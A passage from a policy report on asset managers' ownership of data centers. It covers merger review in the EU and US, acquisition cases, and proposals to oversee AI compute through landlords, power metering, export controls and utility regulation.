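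Ireland spent longer reviewing a much smaller deal than the Commission spent on CyrusOne. Equinix, which had six data centers in Dublin, wanted to buy the telecom company BT's Irish data centers at Citywest and Ballycoolin, also in Dublin. The price was initially reported as €59 million (TechCentral.ie, 2025), well under the US reporting threshold. Equinix notified Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) in January 2025. In May, the CCPC (2025) opened a full investigation to establish whether the purchase would substantially lessen competition.

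The investigation ended in August, 223 days after notification, with no conditions announced. The CCPC said the companies had supplied significant additional information and that it was satisfied the deal could proceed. Its announcement doesn't describe that information, so the case is better evidence of what prompts a close review than of how much concentration Irish officials will accept.

Both kinds of buyer took part in the purchase of atNorth, a Nordic data-center company. In February 2026, the Canadian pension manager CPP Investments and Equinix agreed to buy atNorth from the investment firm Partners Group in a deal valuing it at $4 billion (Equinix, 2026). The Commission approved the deal in August, concluding that atNorth and Equinix have different focuses and that enough other providers would remain, according to MLex's *CPPIB, Equinix win EU approval for AtNorth deal* (2026).

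That conclusion fits how the companies describe themselves. Equinix hosts a broad mix of business customers in shared buildings, while atNorth specializes in high-density colocation and in data centers built for a single customer. The Commission has declined to treat wholesale and retail colocation as separate markets, but it can still find that two landlords in the same market rarely bid against each other. By that reasoning, DigitalBridge's combination of Vantage and DataBank would pass review more easily than BlackRock's combination of CyrusOne and Aligned.

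### Links up and down the supply chain

A buyer may also own a company that supplies the target or buys from it. In NGD's case, Zayo sold network connections to data centers, and both Zayo and Aptum rented colocation space for their own IT services. The Commission tested whether the merged group could cut off rivals and whether it would profit from doing so, and found that neither was the case. Data centers accounted for less than 5 percent of Zayo's and Aptum's sales, and NGD for at most 5 percent of UK demand for outsourced IT.

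Under the Commission's guidelines, a company can harm competition by cutting off rivals only if it has significant market power over what it supplies. Most asset managers would pass this test, because no public figures show one with a dominant share of a large city's colocation. The Commission would then have no reason to examine the manager's stakes in cloud companies or AI developers. A test based on market share could miss a problem during a shortage, when a landlord with 8 percent of a city's colocation may own the only data hall a neocloud can get this year.

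The newest ownership links are between data centers and electricity companies. In October 2026 the Commission used the simplified procedure to approve GIP and EQT's joint purchase of the American power company AES, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears power sector merger, citing minimal market impact* (2026). GIP has influence over CyrusOne and Aligned, and EQT owns EdgeConneX, but the Commission mainly assessed the deal in relation to electricity markets.

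### Selling sites to win approval

Equinix gave up five data centers in London, two in Amsterdam and one in Frankfurt, which was more than people in the industry had expected, according to DatacenterDynamics' *EC approves Equinix acquisition of Telecity*. The Commission required the buyer to be independent of Equinix and to have significant experience of running colocation, so a fund without a data-center company could not have qualified. The buyer of the Frankfurt site also had to compete in that city already.

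Digital Realty bought all eight sites, and the European Commission's *Case M.7678* (2016) sets out the approval. Digital Realty had no running data center in Frankfurt at the time, but it had land and a construction plan there and was already negotiating with customers for space in the unfinished building. Equinix argued that this was real competition because large customers start negotiating at least 12 to 18 months before they move in.

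Equinix also cited the Commission's earlier reasoning that a fully sold data center no longer puts pressure on competitors. Landlord B in the auction example is in this position when it has no space left. The case file therefore lists shares of spare space and spare power as well as revenue. Digital Realty and the five London sites together had 10 to 20 percent of data center revenue in London in 2015, but only 5 to 10 percent of the spare power.

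The same measure would suit today's market, in which almost all data centers are full and tenants sign leases before buildings are built. A landlord's share of a city's operating capacity may matter less than its share of the power due to arrive there in the next three years. If a fund bought two landlords in one city, an authority could require it to sell a site with an unused grid connection instead of a full building, which would have no space for new tenants.

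### What gets past review

A manager can add to its holdings through a series of purchases that are each too small to raise concern. Suppose it has 10 percent of a city's market and buys five landlords with 2 percent each, one after another. The purchases add 40, 48, 56, 64 and 72 points to the HHI, for a total of 280, but each is below the 100 points that US officials treat as a warning sign. According to Equinix, even the sale of eight Telecity and Equinix sites needed no merger filing of its own anywhere, although the Commission had to approve the buyer.

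In some European countries, authorities can choose to review deals below the usual thresholds. Italy used such a power to refer Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai to the European Commission, and Nvidia is challenging the Commission's review. The court heard the case in March 2026, and its judgment will affect how often the Commission can examine small technology deals.

Minority stakes are harder to review because EU merger rules apply only when control changes. The Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 identify minority shareholdings and common ownership by institutions as possible sources of harm, or as factors that make a merger more harmful, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). The Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The new guidelines would let officials consider a stake like the $2.3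 billion of Digital Realty shares that Blackstone agreed to take, but only while reviewing another deal that involves a change of control.

Landlords are likely to resist the idea. According to the replies in *EUs data centre expansion will fast track profits and power* (2026), by the campaigning research group SOMO, Equinix asked SOMO to remove figures for BlackRock's and Vanguard's holdings from a report. Equinix argued that passive funds hold shares for millions of savers and have no "operational control or strategic direction" of the company. That is a fair answer to a claim about control, but the draft guidelines also cover weaker kinds of influence.

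Joint ventures can also go unreported. In the United States, setting up a partnership or limited liability company requires a filing only if one party will control it. If three funds each took a third of a new data-center venture, none of them would have to report, even if each could veto the venture's budget.

Building a data center requires no merger filing. CPP Investments is putting $2.4 billion, presumably Canadian dollars, into AI data centers with EQT and its company EdgeConneX, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *CPP Investments spends $2.4B with EQT to build AI infrastructure* (2026). CPP Investments is also the largest shareholder of atNorth and a co-owner of AirTrunk, so some of its money raises the market share of a landlord that competes with its other investments, without any takeover of a rival. Regulators have a good reason to leave construction alone, because a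 new building gives tenants another choice. The exception would be a landlord that bought up a city's scarce grid connections to keep rivals from using them.

When one asset manager buys another, two data center landlords can become linked even though neither is sold. BlackRock gained joint control of Mainova WebHouse in August 2024. Two months later it bought GIP, which gave it a say over CyrusOne. Both companies have data centers in Frankfurt. An authority reviewing the purchase of a manager could in principle find such an overlap, but it would have to pick it out from everything the manager controls in transport, energy, waste and water.

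### American rules in late 2026

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were still using the 2023 merger guidelines in July 2026, according to Chambers. The guidelines emphasize serial acquisitions more than earlier versions did, and officials can judge these acquisitions as one series.

BlackRock's purchase of GIP did not change the national HHI. The later purchase of Aligned added more than 100 points, but it left the market far below the 1,800-point threshold and BlackRock far below a 30 percent share, so it would not have raised a presumption of harm nationally. It could have raised one in a city where CyrusOne and Aligned are two of only a few landlords.

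Officials now get less information from each merger filing. An expanded notification form that required many more documents and disclosures took effect in February 2025. A federal court in Texas struck it down in February 2026, ruling that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had exceeded its authority. The old form returned on March 19, after an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. The FTC considers the old form inadequate for modern deals and may try to write a new rule, according to Goodwin. Colorado, Washington and California have passed laws that require copies of some federal filings, so their attorneys general may see more deals than before.

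The closest precedent for a fund that buys many local competitors is an anesthesia case. In 2023, the FTC sued the investment firm Welsh Carson and a company it had backed, US Anesthesia Partners, alleging that they had bought up practices between 2014 and 2020 and harmed competition in Houston. Under a settlement announced in January 2025, Welsh Carson must limit its involvement with the company and notify the FTC of future purchases in anesthesia and some related fields.

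A similar order for a data-center investor would close the reporting gap for deals below $133.9 million, but the case is a limited precedent because a settlement binds only the firm that signs it and leaves the legal theory untested. The current FTC has also stressed that it isn't singling out private equity, according to *Facing hurdles*, by the law firm A&O Shearman. A&O Shearman still expects officials to watch serial purchases, whoever makes them.

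No public record shows how closely American officials examined the sales of Aligned and DigitalBridge. Both deals were worth far more than $535.5 million, so the buyers would have had to file unless an exemption applied. US agencies don't issue a decision when they let a deal through, and the waiting period, usually 30 days, just runs out. Each sale took about nine months to close, but other approvals could account for much of that time.

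The broader record suggests neither deal met much resistance from regulators. Goodwin found in mid-2026 that large American deals securing inputs or infrastructure for AI had drawn limited in-depth review and no enforcement action. SoftBank's purchase of DigitalBridge belongs in that group because its main risk comes from SoftBank's interest in OpenAI. The Aligned purchase also combined two landlords under BlackRock's influence, so a public explanation of why it passed would have been more useful than one for the SoftBank deal.

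### The argument over tougher review

Supporters of tougher review can point to how hard it is to undo a merger later. US agencies have no deadline for challenging a completed merger, but in November 2025 the FTC lost its case against Meta over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, more than a decade after those deals. The judge found that Meta had no monopoly in its present market. The FTC has appealed. Data-center landlords could present the same difficulty, because common control might do little harm during a shortage and much more in a slump, when officials would find it hardest to separate the companies.

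The buyers reply that they bring money for new capacity, and the atNorth purchase gives this some support. CPP Investments paid $1.3 billion for about 51 percent of the company, according to Compare the Cloud's *Equinix and CPP Investments Complete $4 Billion Takeover*, so all the equity is worth about $2.6 billion. The company was valued at $4 billion, so the purchase needed only about $1.4 billion of debt. atNorth's buyers arranged $4.1 billion of debt, which leaves roughly $2.7 billion that could pay for expansion. atNorth has projects under way in Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark.

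The draft EU guidelines would give this argument more weight, since they invite companies to show how a merger would increase investment. Delay would also hurt tenants, who can hardly find space. If every fund purchase took as long as Equinix's Dublin deal, some construction would start months later.

But the purchase price goes to the seller rather than into construction. Macquarie had already expanded Aligned about sixfold before selling it, so Aligned could attract construction money without belonging to BlackRock. If officials had objected to the overlap with CyrusOne, another bidder that owned no competing landlord could probably have bought Aligned, perhaps at a somewhat lower price, and kept building. The new capacity counts in a buyer's favor only if the next-best bidder would have built less.

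Officials could test that by asking each buyer how many megawatts it plans to build in every city where it already controls a landlord, and how much of that the target would have built anyway. If the answers are weak, they could require the sale of a powered site in that city, as the Commission required the sale of finished buildings in 2015, and approve the rest of the purchase.

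## Regulating AI compute through the owners of data centers

Merger review ends when a deal closes, so a government that wants to know who is training a powerful AI model, or to stop the training, needs a more lasting source of information and control. Some researchers have proposed using the companies that supply the computing power. If a few asset managers control much of the space where AI runs, officials might need to deal with only a few firms. Whether that would work depends on what those firms know about their tenants and can require of them.

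### Why regulators look to computing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for regulating AI through "compute", or computing power. Anyone with a copy can share training data, algorithms or a finished model, but chips are physical objects that suppliers can withhold and officials can count. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. A few companies also dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, so governments have few firms to regulate. Data-center landlords are much less concentrated than chip makers, so this last point doesn't apply to them.

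Governments also need companies' help because they own little AI computing themselves. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies' share of the computing performance in their dataset rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, although the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving compute providers, the firms that make computing available to AI developers, a role like that of banks in stopping money laundering. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and refuse some transactions. Compute providers would protect AI models from theft, record how much computing each large customer uses, check that customers are doing what they claim, and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal also covers companies that use only their own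 computers, so that developers can't avoid the rules by building their own facilities.

US policy briefly moved in this direction. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report very large training runs and directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers. Commerce proposed a customer identification rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

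Researchers have since found several weaknesses in the idea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the main policies assume, without demonstrating, that hardware controls are technically feasible. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which makes some checks less useful. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. It concludes that oversight through intermediaries is necessary but insufficient, and adds that monitoring how people use a model threatens their privacy more directly than monitoring a training run does.

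Customers who rent bare hardware are especially hard to monitor. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that checking what they run might require advances in confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a computer works on it. Cloud companies face this difficulty even though they own the chips, and a landlord that owns only the building has even less access.

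### What each party can see and do

The table describes an ordinary case, in which an asset manager's platform runs the site and leases halls to a neocloud. Individual contracts differ.

| | Fund manager | Site operator | Chip owner or cloud | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's identity | Knows large tenants, whose leases it approves | Knows its tenants, but not always their customers | Knows its own customers | Knows who pays the bill, often the landlord |
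| Power drawn | Can ask the platform | Meters each tenant | Can measure each server | Meters the whole site |
| Chips installed | No direct view | Sees equipment arrive, but may not know the models | Has an exact inventory | No view |
| Workloads run | No view | Only clues from the power readings | Can probably tell large training runs from everyday use | Only coarse clues |
| Refusing a lease | Can veto large leases | Can refuse before signing | Can refuse its own customers | Usually has to serve, but can take years to connect a site |
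| Entering the site | Only through the operator | Controls the gate; the lease limits access to tenants' halls | Enters its own halls | Reaches its own equipment |
| Cutting supply | Only through the operator | Can, after a serious breach of the lease | Can close an account quickly | Can, under rules on nonpayment and safety |

The entries for the chip owner largely follow Heim and colleagues, who judge that a provider could probably identify large training runs and estimate how many calculations a customer has run, mostly from data it already collects. It couldn't check what data went into a model without seeing the customer's code and files. Providers already close accounts.

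A landlord knows much less because it doesn't control the computers. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025), a paper on secure computing, explains that a cloud company runs the software that divides each server among customers, while a colocation provider is responsible only for power and networking. The paper treats the landlord as a possible attacker that could learn tenants' secrets from physical signals their machines give off. One of its defenses is to destroy the sensitive data on a server if anyone breaks into the server's cage. Tenants that take such precautions are unlikely to welcome inspections by their landlord.

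Landlords are better placed to protect sites, because they already employ guards and control who enters. Lawfare, a national-security publication, recommends vetting hardware that enters shared buildings and advises companies with frontier AI systems to find out who their neighbors are. A rival or a foreign government could rent the space next door, and the landlord may be the only party that knows both tenants' names.

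### What a real lease leaves the landlord

Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) includes much of the lease that CoreWeave signed in August 2025 for one of Applied Digital's buildings. The landlord provides 24-hour guards, key cards and cameras, and maintains the cooling and backup power. It also bills CoreWeave for the electricity the building consumes, so it knows who its tenant is and how much power the tenant uses.

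The lease contains little about what the computers may do. CoreWeave can use the space for any lawful "general datacenter use." It can also let its customers install equipment there without asking the landlord, so the landlord may not know whose servers are in the building.

CoreWeave can take over the electricity contract if the utility agrees, and the landlord would then have no further rights under it. A regulator that had relied on the landlord's power bills would have to go to CoreWeave or the utility instead.

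The landlord has limited ways to force CoreWeave out. It can end the lease after a default, but CoreWeave first gets notice and time to fix the problem, and breaking most of the building's rules doesn't count as a default. The landlord has also given up any claim on the equipment as security, so it couldn't keep the chips for unpaid rent. CoreWeave negotiated more protection against an unwelcome landlord than the landlord did against unwelcome customers of CoreWeave. The lease's definition of an acceptable new landlord excludes CoreWeave's competitors and anyone under sanctions.

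Small tenants tend to accept stricter terms. 11:11 Systems' sample colocation contract (2024) lets the provider limit or suspend power if a customer draws more than its allowance and doesn't fix the problem. The clause protects the building's electrical system. A regulator could ask for a similar clause about illegal use, but the customers who accept such contracts rarely train large models.

Under a triple-net lease, the landlord often knows even less. In one arrangement that Morgan Lewis describes, the landlord maintains the building, and the tenant uses its own staff or hires the same operating company at several sites. In the strictest version, the tenant may have its own guards and its own account with the utility, so the landlord would know little beyond the tenant's name. For example, when the Blackstone trust completes its purchase from Amazon, it will own most of 13 buildings but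 have little reason to follow how they are used, so officials who want to know what happens there should ask Amazon.

### Reading the power meter

A site's total power use is a poor guide to whether it trains AI, because ten megawatts could run thousands of AI chips or none. A utility can see a load of that size, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. The paper adds that an operator can generate its own power off the grid, which would keep the load out of the utility's records.

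A meter that takes readings more often could reveal much more. When many chips train a model together, they calculate and exchange results in a cycle that repeats roughly once a second, and their power use rises and falls with it. Inference, the work of answering users, has no such steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated data centers doing both and wrote software that tracks the rhythm even as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96 percent of runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

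The meter would have to take at least two readings a second. Billing meters that record one figure every 15 minutes average out the rhythm. Checking all 288 five-minute recordings in a day would also produce about three false alarms at a site doing only inference. Officials would need to combine many recordings before acting, as Kimpson and colleagues do in a separate test that covers a whole day.

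The method has not been tested in a real data center full of AI chips, and other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger a false detection. It would use a meter on the cable that feeds the building, without access to the tenant's software. If it works outside simulations, landlords and utilities could provide useful information on what runs in a building as well as who rents it. Someone would still have to require the meter, and tenants could resist it in lease negotiations.

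### How many owners a regulator would need

A regulator would have to deal with between four and nine companies to cover half of leased US capacity. The number depends on which total is used for leased capacity and on whether the regulator counts operators or the firms that control them. The calculation uses the 2025 capacities from the concentration example and lists CyrusOne under BlackRock.

| Capacity to cover half of | Total, MW | Operators needed | Controlling owners needed |
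|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 largest US landlords | 7,423 | 5 | 4 |
| Those 17 plus all capacity outside ABI Research's top 25 | 10,539 | 9 | 6 |

The six owners in the second row are DigitalBridge, BlackRock, Equinix, Blackstone, Digital Realty and Blue Owl, which together have 5,427 megawatts. There are seven if CyrusOne counts as a separate company because KKR can block BlackRock. A regulator could get to know six or seven firms well, but nine would be manageable too, so asset managers' purchases have made the job only slightly easier.

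A rule that bound asset managers alone could also miss most of the power on Epoch AI's list of large AI sites. Asset managers have a known stake in the buildings behind only about 13 percent of that power.

Regulating the users of the chips covers more capacity than regulating landlords does. Based on figures from Synergy and CRN, hyperscalers rent just over half of the capacity that landlords own worldwide. A rule for hyperscalers would cover that half and everything in their own buildings, without requiring anything from landlords.

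Landlords would be most useful for finding companies that regulators don't know about yet. A new neocloud can order chips through a reseller and avoid press coverage, but it can't occupy 20 megawatts without a landlord or a site of its own. If the six owners had to report every tenant above, say, 10 megawatts, regulators could compare the list with the cloud companies and developers they already supervise. The list would omit sublet space unless the rule also covered tenants' customers.

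### The cost of relying on a few large owners

Regulators can contact a few large owners more easily than hundreds of small ones, but large owners are harder to pressure. In July 2025 Blackstone announced plans to invest $25 billion in data centers and gas power in Pennsylvania, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *From Power Plants to Processors* (2025). A state that depends on one investor for that much construction has a reason to regulate it leniently. This is a risk more than a demonstrated harm, because governments have asked landlords for so little information about AI that landlords have had little to lobby against.

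Cross-border ownership can help one government at another's expense. US companies operated only 18 percent of the 775 foreign data-center projects that Richardson and colleagues studied, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. Richardson and colleagues argue that a government can use a company's nationality as a legal basis for regulating what it does abroad. The US government could therefore give orders about computing in other countries, and hosting a data center might not give a country control over it. The study covers operators, many of them cloud companies. The US government may also be able to regulate computing abroad through American funds that own foreign landlords, but a landlord has less to report than a cloud company.

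A single failure can also affect many customers. In November 2025, a cooling failure at one CyrusOne data center near Chicago stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, for about ten hours. Data center companies under the same manager usually run their own systems, so common ownership adds technical risk mainly if the manager merges their building controls or security teams. A regulator could create the same weakness by requiring one monitoring system across all of a manager's sites, since an intruder who got into it could reach them all.

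### Export controls, and a tenant that lost its space

The American rules with the most influence on data centers abroad are export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. They can also apply to foreign companies. For example, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), an operator breaks US law if it buys chips knowing that someone exported them without the necessary license, even if the chips were already abroad when it bought them.

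Under these rules, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. According to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), such standards can affect financiers and vendors as well as operators, although the standards are relatively untested in export-control enforcement. A landlord that never buys chips is less exposed than a cloud company. Asset managers would take on more risk if they carried out the plans they signed with Nvidia in August to finance chips, especially if they owned the chips.

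A case in Malaysia shows how a landlord might respond when the government investigates a tenant. Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital owns, leased space in Malaysia to Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian company that US officials suspect of smuggling Nvidia chips. After the US began investigating, Bridge replaced Megaspeed with the cloud company Zenlayer, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* puts the capacity of the space at 68.4 megawatts.

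Bridge acted on suspicion, without waiting for a court. It was also trying to double a loan to at least $5 billion, which may have given it a financial reason to act against a tenant under investigation. A shortage of space probably made this easier, since another customer was ready to move in, and a landlord with empty halls might have waited. The case is weak evidence that landlords can detect wrongdoing, because public reports describe Bridge responding to a US investigation. Removing a tenant also doesn't show where its chips went.

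American officials have been setting duties for data centers case by case. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have limited how much computing power many countries could buy and required checks on customers. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, but Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the administration still applies many of the same requirements to individual countries and deals. When it authorized chip sales to some Middle Eastern countries, for example, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Duties set in individual licenses are hard for outsiders to compare, and a landlord may have them at only some of its sites.

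The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, covers AI and chip companies but not landlords, and no asset manager signed it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Google, Meta and SpaceX run some of the large self-built sites that a rule for landlords would miss, so the accord and a landlord rule could complement each other. But the published commitments cover the companies' internal safety controls and don't create a system for reporting computing use.

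### Energy, security and ownership rules elsewhere

Many governments now class data centers as critical infrastructure, which brings resilience and reporting duties, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI and Data Center Development*. Four sets of rules show how much landlords already have to tell officials.

| Rule | Who has to act | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | Owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Yearly figures that include power, energy use, data traffic and waste heat |
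| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Data-center and cloud companies, except most small ones | Security measures, and a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours |
| UK cybersecurity bill, introduced in November 2025 | Data centers of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW if a company runs them only for itself | Security measures and incident reports |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators that handle important data, and their large or influential investors | Details of ownership and control, and reports of cyberattacks |

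EU officials can see from the energy reports that data center owners file how much power a building uses, but not which AI developer uses it. The reporting threshold is 500 kilowatts, which is low enough to include a neocloud's small hall. Adding a question about AI chips would be a small change to the reports, though landlords would have to get the answer from their tenants.

The cybersecurity rules were designed to keep services running, so they treat companies' own data centers more lightly because fewer outside customers depend on them. For AI oversight, these data centers should face stricter rules, since a company that trains models in its own building has no landlord or cloud provider to report it. EU law closes part of this gap by covering hyperscalers as cloud companies. Britain classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which meant government help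 in emergencies, and the British bill is meant to add legal duties.

Australia's law is the most useful for tracing ownership. Anyone who holds at least 10 percent of a covered asset, or a smaller stake that brings influence over it, must report the details to the government. The government keeps them in a confidential register, which gives officials the kind of information that researchers spend weeks piecing together from press releases. Blackstone controls AirTrunk, a data center company that started in Sydney, so it would have to report its interest in any AirTrunk site the law covers. The law has no provisions on AI training.

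The European Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act, announced in 2025, aims instead to at least triple the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years. A government that is competing for data-center construction is less willing to impose new duties on the builders.

### When a data center owner buys the power company

In the United States, asset managers that own data centers have been buying electricity companies, and state utility commissions can often reject those purchases or attach conditions. This gives state officials leverage over BlackRock and Blackstone that they seldom have over a data-center platform.

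BlackRock's GIP and CPP Investments agreed in May 2024 to buy ALLETE for $6.2 billion. ALLETE owns Minnesota Power, which serves about 150,000 customers. In July 2025, administrative law judge Megan McKenzie recommended that the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission reject the deal. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which opposed it, quotes her finding that the buyers had "carefully committed to do very little" and left most of the commitments to holding companies or the utility. She also found that confidential documents showed that the buyers intended to pursue higher profits than public markets would allow.

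The commission approved the purchase unanimously that October, after the buyers had accepted several conditions:

- a one-year freeze on Minnesota Power's base rates
- $50 million in credits on customers' bills
- up to $3.5 million to forgive household debts and help low-income customers
- guaranteed access to capital for ALLETE's renewable-energy goals for five years

The credits equal 0.8 percent of the purchase price, or about $333 per customer if shared equally. None of these conditions concerns data centers, although GIP also has influence over two data center companies, CyrusOne and Aligned, and a utility decides when a new site gets power. If either company wanted to build in northern Minnesota, rivals might worry that Minnesota Power would connect it ahead of them. The commission could have required Minnesota Power to publish the order in which it connects large customers, or to charge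 new data centers the full cost of the equipment they need.

GIP and EQT's purchase of AES raises the same issue on a larger scale. AES's utilities in Ohio, Indiana and El Salvador serve about 2.7 million customers. The European Commission looked mainly at competition in electricity markets, but American utility regulators also have to consider local rates.

Blackstone agreed in May 2025 to pay $11.5 billion for TXNM Energy, which delivers electricity to 800,000 homes and businesses in New Mexico and Texas. Blackstone hoped to complete the purchase in the second half of 2026 and needed approval from both states' utility commissions and several federal agencies. New Mexico's commission had rejected an earlier bid from Avangrid because it thought the risks outweighed the benefits to customers. Local opponents argue that Blackstone wants households to pay for grid expansion that would serve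 its data centers.

Federal regulators have shown less interest in this overlap. Blackstone also bought a 744-megawatt gas plant in Loudoun County, Virginia. The campaign group Public Citizen objected that Blackstone's application left out as much as 1,000 megawatts of demand from the company's data centers in the state. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the purchase, which closed in August 2025. Regulators can also reach different conclusions about the same deal. According to Milbank's *Power Play* (2026), the Justice Department made Constellation sell six power plants when it bought Calpine, while FERC had asked it to sell four, and Texas and New York had not asked it to sell any.

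States may have less say over smaller stakes. Blackstone paid $2.16 billion for 19.9 percent of NIPSCO, a utility in northern Indiana. NIPSCO has since set up a subsidiary, GenCo, to supply data centers, and campaigners worry that Indiana's regulator will have less oversight of GenCo than of NIPSCO.

If one manager controlled both a data center's landlord and the local utility, it could know the tenant's name and the site's total power use, and influence when the site was connected to the grid. It would also be supervised more closely, because state commissions set a utility's rates and can examine its books, including payments to companies with the same owner. Officials could use those powers to ask how much electricity the manager's data centers receive and on what terms. They have no comparable access to a fund that owns only the data centers.
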